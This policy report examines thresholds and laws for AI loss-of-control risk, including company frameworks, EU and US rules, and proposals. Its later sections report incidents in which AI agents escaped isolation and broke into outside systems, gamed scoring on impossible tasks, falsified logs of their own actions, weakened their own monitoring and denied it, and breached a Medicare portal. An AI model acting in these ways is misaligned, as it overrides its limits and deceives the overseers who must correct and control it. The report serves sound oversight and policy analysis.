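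Safeguards against loss of control were the least developed part of companies' plans for treating risk. The median score was 6% and the highest was OpenAI's 30%, while the best score for securing models against theft was 74%. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Meta's 2026 framework still fits this pattern. Its plans for loss of control include "researching" ways to keep models monitorable and developing safety cases in advance, whereas for biological weapons it gives an example standard of at least 80% safe responses on one test.

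The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, which may be better or worse than what they do. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are for 2025 versions, so they don't cover Anthropic's third policy or Meta's second.

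The study and the Oxford memo share three authors, so it is unsurprising that both call for companies to state their risk tolerance in numbers. This may not yet be possible for loss of control. The low scores on safeguards are harder to excuse, because a company can describe its monitoring or promise a shutdown drill without estimating any probabilities.

### Setting a threshold with numbers

The memo describes two ways to attach safeguards to a tier. A regulator can require particular measures whatever they cost. According to the memo, this may suit protecting model weights from theft. Alternatively, a company can have a risk budget and choose any combination of safeguards that keeps it within that budget. The second method requires a way to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

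The earlier calculation for a $10 million safeguard gives a general rule. If a safeguard costs C per year and removes a share e of an expected loss L, it is worth applying when the yearly probability p of losing control is high enough that

p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L).

Take a monitoring system that costs $20 million a year and would prevent half of the loss. C ÷ e is then $40 million, and the threshold depends on L:

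| Expected loss if control fails | Apply the safeguard if the yearly probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1.4 billion (where Stix and colleagues' "bounded" loss of control begins) | 1 in 35 |
| $30 billion (the cheapest scenario they priced) | 1 in 750 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 25,000 |
| $550 trillion (their figure for extinction) | 1 in 13.75 million |

The highest threshold is nearly 400,000 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the other terms matters far less. Varying the share of the loss that the system prevents from 10% to 90% would change the threshold by a factor of nine, and doubling the system's cost would double the threshold.

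Averaging the possible losses doesn't help much. Suppose that experts agree that a loss of control would cost $1.4 billion with a probability of 90%, $30 billion with a probability of 9.9%, and $550 trillion with a probability of 0.1%. The expected loss is

0.9 × $1.4 billion + 0.099 × $30 billion + 0.001 × $550 trillion ≈ $554 billion,

which puts the threshold at about 1 in 13,900. More than 99% of that expected loss comes from the least likely outcome. If the experts lowered its probability from 0.1% to 0.01% and moved the difference to the $30 billion case, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,500. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% here, yet a company with a model at 1 in 5,000 would buy the monitoring system under one guess and reject it under the other.

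This is a good argument for the memo's fallback to scenarios, because a scenario fixes L. If the tier is about a $30 billion disruption of infrastructure, the threshold is 1 in 750, and experts only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that. They may still disagree, but only about one number. The result also errs in a known direction, because it leaves out any worse outcomes the same safeguard would prevent.

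Costs can also be large enough to matter. If OpenAI's 20% overhead applied to work that used $1 billion of computing, C would be $200 million. With the same e and a $30 billion loss, the threshold would be 1 in 75. At that cost, a company might reasonably use tiers to monitor its most dangerous agents closely and the rest more cheaply.

### One model under two frameworks

Heron is a hypothetical model that writes most of its developer's code, including the code that trains the next model, and can start jobs on the company's main computers. It reliably completes software tasks that take a professional three hours, but it can't do the work of a senior research engineer. When evaluators tell it to carry out a hidden side task, it tries, and the monitors nearly always catch it. It does well on tests of honesty.

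Under Meta's framework, Heron passes the first checkpoint because it can complete tasks of two hours or more. On the harder tests that follow, it neither matches a senior engineer nor consistently evades the monitors. Meta would probably rate it moderate or lower, a rating that requires no specific safeguards against loss of control.

Heron probably does cross a threshold under Anthropic's policy, because people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it has some capacity to work autonomously and hide what it is doing. Anthropic would have to report on the model's capabilities and propensities, its own monitoring, and the overall risk. Under Anthropic's industry-wide standard, the developer should also make a strong argument that Heron won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely.

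In their frameworks, Meta assesses whether the model could defeat oversight, while Anthropic also assesses how much damage it could do from the position people have given it. If the company took away Heron's access and used it only to summarise documents, Anthropic's threshold would no longer apply, but Meta's rating would stay the same.

Suppose that the next version, Heron 2, evades the monitors in nine attempts out of ten. If further analysis confirmed the danger, Meta would have to rate the model's risk as at least "high" and couldn't deploy it until safeguards had reduced that risk. The same would be true if evaluators couldn't rule out such evasion with reasonable confidence, which sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company. Under Anthropic's policy, Heron 2 is past the same threshold as Heron. The argument for its safety would have to be much stronger, but the company's plan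 for that threshold is to report the risk, and it sets no fixed point at which the company must stop using the model.

Meta's framework also has a gap, because its section on loss of control lacks a rule that Meta uses only for cybersecurity. Under that rule, a model that passes the simple tests counts provisionally as high risk, and Meta won't deploy it as planned until the harder tests are complete. An assessor designing a new framework could combine Anthropic's trigger, under which heavy reliance and wide access are enough to start a review, with Meta's consequences, including the provisional rating from its cybersecurity rule.

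## What laws and legislative proposals attach to the risk

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, as Meta and Anthropic both did in 2026, and outsiders can do little beyond objecting, whereas laws are harder to change. By December 2026, binding laws in the European Union and California covered loss of control, and New York's was due to follow in January. But none of these laws sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. They mostly require the company to choose a level itself or to publish the one it has chosen.

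### Two kinds of legal trigger

An entry criterion, usually an amount of computing power or revenue, determines whether a developer falls under a law. A risk finding, such as evidence that an agent can evade its monitors, changes what a developer already under the law has to do. People easily confuse the two. A model that has "crossed the EU threshold" was trained with a lot of computing power, which doesn't show whether anyone can switch it off.

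Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because it is easy to check. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's line of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

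The developer knows these figures before training starts, when there is no model to test. An inspector can compare them with the number of chips and how long they ran. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they need 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A company would struggle to hide that much computing. A model also cannot lower its own figure by recognising that it is being tested.

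Compute is a poor measure of loss-of-control risk because it is at best a rough guide to capability, and it gets rougher with time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, and less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ soon afterwards. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one, and better scaffolding can improve an agent without further training.

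Compute also leaves out propensity and affordance, so it would give the same result for the bank and the games studio in the earlier example. Regulators can reasonably use compute to choose whom to examine, but it shouldn't determine their conclusions.

### The EU route, step by step

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

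Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical coding model from the comparison of company frameworks, has signed the Code and wants to sell Heron in Europe.

1. Training Heron takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the Act, there is a presumption that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the line. It can argue that Heron is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable.
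2. The developer identifies Heron's systemic risks. It has to include loss of control, which is one of the Code's four specified risks.
3. It defines tiers for loss of control. They must be measurable and based on capability, though the developer may add propensity or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that Heron has not reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.
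4. It tests Heron and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
5. It applies a safety margin, which has to allow for later gains in capability, weak elicitation, and safeguards that might be circumvented or switched off.
6. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
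7. Before release, it sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that justifies the decision. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These are much like the defeaters in a safety case.

The third step is stricter for loss of control than for most other risks. A company that finds tiers unsuitable for a risk to privacy, for example, can use other criteria, but the Code doesn't allow this for the four specified risks, which include loss of control. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which set no limit for misalignment, is hard to reconcile with this rule. Anthropic's threshold for heavily used systems with wide access probably qualifies only because it also mentions a capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge.

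Letting companies set their own tiers is the weak point. The rule about an unreached tier stops a company from running out of tiers, but a company whose model reaches the top one can add another above it. Heron's developer could define the unacceptable tier as "keeps 1,000 copies running for a year despite a national effort to stop them". That is measurable, and Heron hasn't reached it. The developer would have to justify the definition to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework, and an alert official ought to reject it. But the public sees at most a summary, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict the Office is.

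Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has already told the Office about the Hugging Face break-in.

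The EU AI Act may not cover a model that a company hasn't released. Its duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 might be exempt, depending on how the company uses it, which would leave a serious gap in the Act's coverage of loss-of-control risk.

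### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly covers internal use of models. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An agent that copies itself to rented servers has evaded control, but it poses a catastrophic risk under the law only if harm on that scale is a foreseeable result.

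A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, which may be "multiple-tiered", and how the developer manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents.

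SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal obligations, but it doesn't require the company to stop at any threshold. If Meta's framework rules out deploying a high-risk model until safeguards have reduced the risk, California's attorney general could sue Meta for deploying it anyway. The drawback is that a company that promises less has fewer obligations. Anthropic, for example, states in its current policy that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, which leaves the attorney general little to enforce on that point.

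The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns that in under 11 minutes, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought its definitions, including that of catastrophic risk, close to California's. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. It would have been the only rule in either state under which a risk finding could stop a release.

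Congress could still override both laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft had not become law by early December.

### The US executive order in practice

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking companies to give the government early access to their most advanced AI models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the administration had cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. The White House statement quoted by Newsday describes a voluntary process for sharing models with advanced cyber capabilities and doesn't mention loss of control.

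Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

Compulsory action soon followed the voluntary order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, which seems fair.

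The dispute with Anthropic was about misuse. The administration wanted the company to fix a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *AI #173*, a thezvi newsletter written a week into the withdrawal, argues that no fix was possible because a model that can write secure code necessarily understands how to attack insecure code.

The episode shows that the US government can take a model off the market within days, without any law written for the purpose. The EU's procedure would probably take much longer. But a developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president to publish the framework behind the order. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was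 still refusing. As a result, nobody outside the process can tell whether evidence that an agent evades oversight would delay the agent's release.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, with no penalties of its own. A national standards committee published version 2.0 in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. That version lists preventing loss of control as a principle and warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control.

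The framework grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely they use it. These criteria describe what loss of control depends on better than training compute does, because the setting largely determines the system's affordances, but they are much harder to verify. Officials could agree on a model's training compute to within a few per cent and still disagree about how "intelligent" it is. China's binding rules for generative AI, which date from 2023, deal mainly with services offered to the public and the content they produce.

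| Rules | Who they cover | What a bad risk finding leads to | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The company can't proceed until it judges the risk acceptable | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Whatever the company's framework promises | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
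| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Whatever the company's framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order | Companies that volunteer | Unpublished; the government has used export controls | None under the order | In use |
| China's framework | No fixed entry criterion | Stronger precautions, as guidance | None | Published guidance |

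### What would trigger a limit under the main proposals

Four American proposals would go further, and they differ most in what would trigger a limit.

| Proposal | Trigger | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | A developer above 10²⁶ operations doesn't take part in government testing | No deployment, and a fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Sanders-Casar ban (September 2026) | A model has, or could easily be given, broadly human-level abilities, or could disempower humanity | Permanent ban, with a pause on advanced AI until a regulator is ready |
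| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | A model crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards; separately, any new frontier model | An agency can block training or release; a wait of 60 to 90 days before the model helps to build the next |
| Microsoft's proposal (December 2026) | AI research becomes more autonomous, capable and risky | Stronger safeguards, then limits |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's broad definition of loss of control only determines what the Department of Energy would test for. A company could take part, get terrible results and still deploy, unless Congress passed another law based on the programme's findings. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that any change to the bill's 10²⁶ criterion would need a joint resolution of Congress. That protects companies from a regulator who keeps broadening the bill's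 coverage, but it also means the number would probably go out of date, as the limits on computer exports did in the 1990s.

The ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is based on capability. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who tried to evade the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

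The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown. The difference matters to developers because they could repair such a model under the summary's account, but the model would be illegal under Common Dreams' account.

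Amodei's plan has changed over the year. According to Quartz (2026), the version Anthropic published in June would have covered models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It listed loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks and would have let the government block or delay deployment.

The November version also covers what happens inside the company, as Parekh (2026) describes more fully in the technology newsletter *AI*. Companies would have to assess every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test for loss of control among other risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability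 thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train and thinks it is the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

The waiting period is a different sort of trigger. It applies to every model that advances the frontier, whether or not anyone has found a risk, so a model can't avoid it by behaving well in a safety test. (It might still avoid it by hiding how capable it is.)

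Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes "graduated boundaries" for AI that does AI research. People could keep using AI to help with research they direct, but safeguards and limits would tighten as the AI worked more autonomously. Microsoft also wants compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. For other dangerous capabilities, it wants legislation that lets governments first request information and extra tests and then, if necessary, restrict a developer's access to computing power.

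Gradual measures suit a risk this hard to measure because they let a regulator act on weak evidence without banning anything. But Microsoft's summary puts no numbers on the boundaries, and "human-directed" could mean that a researcher approves every experiment or that she sets a goal and reads the results months later. The boundary would need a countable limit, such as how many experiments an agent may start before a person reviews them.

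These choices would determine how Heron 2, the hypothetical model that evades its monitors nine times in ten, is regulated. If it took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't cover it, because all three start at 10²⁶. The EU rules would, and so would Anthropic's June proposal if the developer were large enough. Under the November plan, an agency could block it for lack of adequate safeguards. Under Microsoft's plan, the limits would depend on how independently it worked on its successor. Sanders and Casar's agency would have to decide whether evading a monitor is close enough to subverting a shutdown command.

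By early December none of the four had become law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay. The leading companies did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Parekh points out that a bill still needs the president's signature.

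### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would be too high for the many small custom models businesses use.

The arithmetic partly supports his argument. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Entry criteria are the obvious remedy. The June proposal would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research. At the $500 million revenue threshold, compliance would take 4% of revenue, which would be a burden but would hardly keep out a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

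Exempting small developers also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. This objection is weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because small models mostly lack the abilities needed to evade a determined search. It will get stronger as those abilities spread.

Some of Amodei's plan may not favour his company. A compulsory wait for models that advance the frontier hurts the leader most, because rivals can catch up in the meantime. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

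Still, a company can sincerely want regulation and prefer the version that suits it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That seems right, especially for thresholds, because the two companies already set very different ones for automated research and each would presumably like the law to use its own. An agency would be harder to capture than the current confidential process if it published its proposed thresholds and its reasons, and invited evidence from smaller developers.

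Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says fears about AI are "becoming a panic". But several of those developers are asking for rules because they don't trust their competitors to hold back voluntarily, and he doesn't address this.

### Traits that present models already have

A ban on dangerous traits has to define them in a way that covers future systems but not every current one. This is difficult for loss of control because current agents already show many of the warning signs. Sanders and Casar's main definition, a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", arguably covers the best models of 2026.

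Defining a trait as a capability makes the problem worse. Any competent coding agent can write a program that ignores a command to stop, so in a sense it is capable of subverting shutdown, even if it has never tried. Removing that capability might mean removing most of its ability to program. The newsletter author's point about Anthropic's jailbreak applies here too, since the knowledge is the same however it is used.

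Supporters of a pause could reply that the law is meant to cover present systems. If today's agents break into other companies' computers, it would be odd to exempt them. That position is coherent, but it supports stopping now, which doesn't require a list of precursors.

If a law is meant to let most models continue, it is better to define the trait by behaviour, rate and conditions. For example, a limit could apply if an agent with its normal permissions keeps working after an authorised stop command in more than one in 1,000 varied trials, or if its developer fails a timed shutdown drill. Showing that the rate is below that threshold takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result could still be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. But a court could tell whether the developer had met the standard.

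### Limits that are too weak to matter

Other critics think the proposals demand too little. Anthropic has started its own waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

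Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and says the company may lengthen the period. METR's ordinary evaluations take at least one or two weeks, so 14 days is about long enough to find out what a new model can do but leaves almost no time to fix anything. A longer period would be more useful, though neither length limits how much more capable each generation can be than the last.

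Compulsory testing can also be weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a June 2026 proposal for CAISI to evaluate models before release, found that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An agency too understaffed to meet its deadlines would therefore approve models by default.

The staffing problem looks solvable because there are only about five frontier developers. If each released four major models a year and each evaluation took two weeks, one team working without a break could evaluate all 20 in 40 weeks. Releases tend to come in clusters, so the agency would need several teams. It would need more teams still to examine safeguards and internal use, work that took METR months for four companies. The deadline rule is easier to fix. A law could extend the deadline automatically when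 a developer is slow to provide access, and require a decision from a named official before an untested model goes on sale.

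## Classifying incidents and reopening the tier decision

Evaluators can only check for problems they have thought of, and in 2026 some agents broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations. After such an incident, the developer has to decide whether its earlier judgement of the model still holds, usually before it knows exactly what happened.

### What to do after an incident

1. **Contain it.** Staff stop every run that could be involved, cancel the agents' passwords, and copy the logs before they rebuild anything.
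2. **Establish what the system did and what it had permission to do.** Investigators need the agent's instructions, its actual access and a list of the active safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants them to ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances.
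3. **Classify it.** The company records which abilities people lost (to direct, modify or shut down the system), for how long, what harm followed, and which explanations fit.
4. **Report it.** Victims should hear first because they may have passwords to change, followed by regulators and the public.
5. **Reassess the tier.** The company finds the step in its safety case that failed and checks which other models depend on the same step.
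6. **Decide whether to pause**, and write down what would end the pause.

A company has to start some steps before it has finished earlier ones. METR thinks a full inquiry into root causes could take weeks or months, and a victim shouldn't have to wait that long for a warning, so the first classification is provisional.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents turned an internal service that supplied them with software into a message board. They also used the service to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face.

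There had been warnings for weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team saw some of this, but the people who later led the response didn't grasp its significance |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the internal service | A monitor raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
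| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and got back online | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until 19 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the break-in, and they began containment and told Hugging Face |

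OpenAI could not contain these agents for 12 days in July, or on and off for about eight weeks counting from May. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. On Apollo Research's scale, the break-in would count as a deviation, the mildest degree, unless the damage turns out to exceed $1.4 billion.

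*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examined the agents' motives. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they got those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

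The agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified commands, all on a small scale. A safety case that relies on monitors reading those records would be weaker as a result, even though the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than the security staff.

One explanation for the break-in is misalignment. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Another explanation is over-persistence, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many security experts blame poor security. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that these experts think basic controls could have prevented many such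 incidents.

These explanations are compatible. Weak security explains how the agents could get out, while training and impossible tasks help explain why they tried. Misalignment must also be part of the explanation, because some agents carried on after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised.

METR's inquiry had important limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read most of it. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though it twice invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The inquiry didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The report therefore can't settle whether staff should have stopped the run in June, which may be the most useful question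 for other companies.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and a law to compel that access after severe incidents. That seems right when an incident harms someone outside the company, because a company has an interest in limiting an inquiry into its own mistakes.

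### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to search their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A fourth incident, from January, became known in August.

All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes them as follows:

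- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
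- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the incidents also showed misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

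The evidence for the new view comes from experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have been enough for Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 needed a barrier that worked whatever it concluded about its surroundings.

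Misconfiguration also can't explain a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

The harm was real but limited, so these incidents are deviations too. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents, and doesn't think the behaviour is likely in ordinary use. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days METR had at OpenAI.

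### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is smaller but harder to dismiss as an artificial test, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

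The break-in took place between about four and five in the morning. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in.

Over-persistence is the most natural explanation, since the agent seems to have been trying only to finish its research. It is also a form of misalignment, because nobody who asks for a report on medical spending wants the agent to break in somewhere to complete it. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which might have stopped it. The deviation was very minor in terms of harm, but OpenAI didn't record the incident until 12 August, so for 54 days nobody could have corrected the behaviour or warned the victim.

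### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases with no outside victim. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one then denied it. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

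That ranking makes sense if severity means damage. For loss of control, though, these cases may matter more than the Medicare breach, because staff rely on monitoring to find every other problem. METR's catalogue of incidents from real use had contained no agent that effectively disabled its monitors. The false denial also makes the innocent explanation less convincing, although an agent can give a wrong account of its actions without intending to deceive.

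An assessor would want to know how long the monitoring stayed weak and what else the agents did in that time. If staff have an independent record of those hours, the cases are minor deviations. Without one, the company can't be sure how serious they were.

| Case | Delay before the developer noticed | Known harm | Main explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 days from the July breakout, after several missed warnings | Servers entered, private code and credentials taken | Misalignment, impossible tasks and weak isolation |
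| Anthropic's four incidents | About seven months for the January case | Data copied, records deleted, malicious software installed | Misconfiguration, then biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | Internal files read | Over-persistence without the usual safeguards |
| Weakened monitoring | Unclear | None known outside OpenAI | Over-persistence, or something OpenAI can't yet explain |

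Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control don't help to rank these cases, because all of the cases are probably deviations. The abilities in the EU definition are more informative. In every case the developer failed to direct its agents reliably. Staff never tried and failed to shut an agent down, as far as the companies' accounts show, but for long periods they didn't know they needed to try.

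### Who was told, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was involved, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public a day later. It also informed the EU's AI Office.

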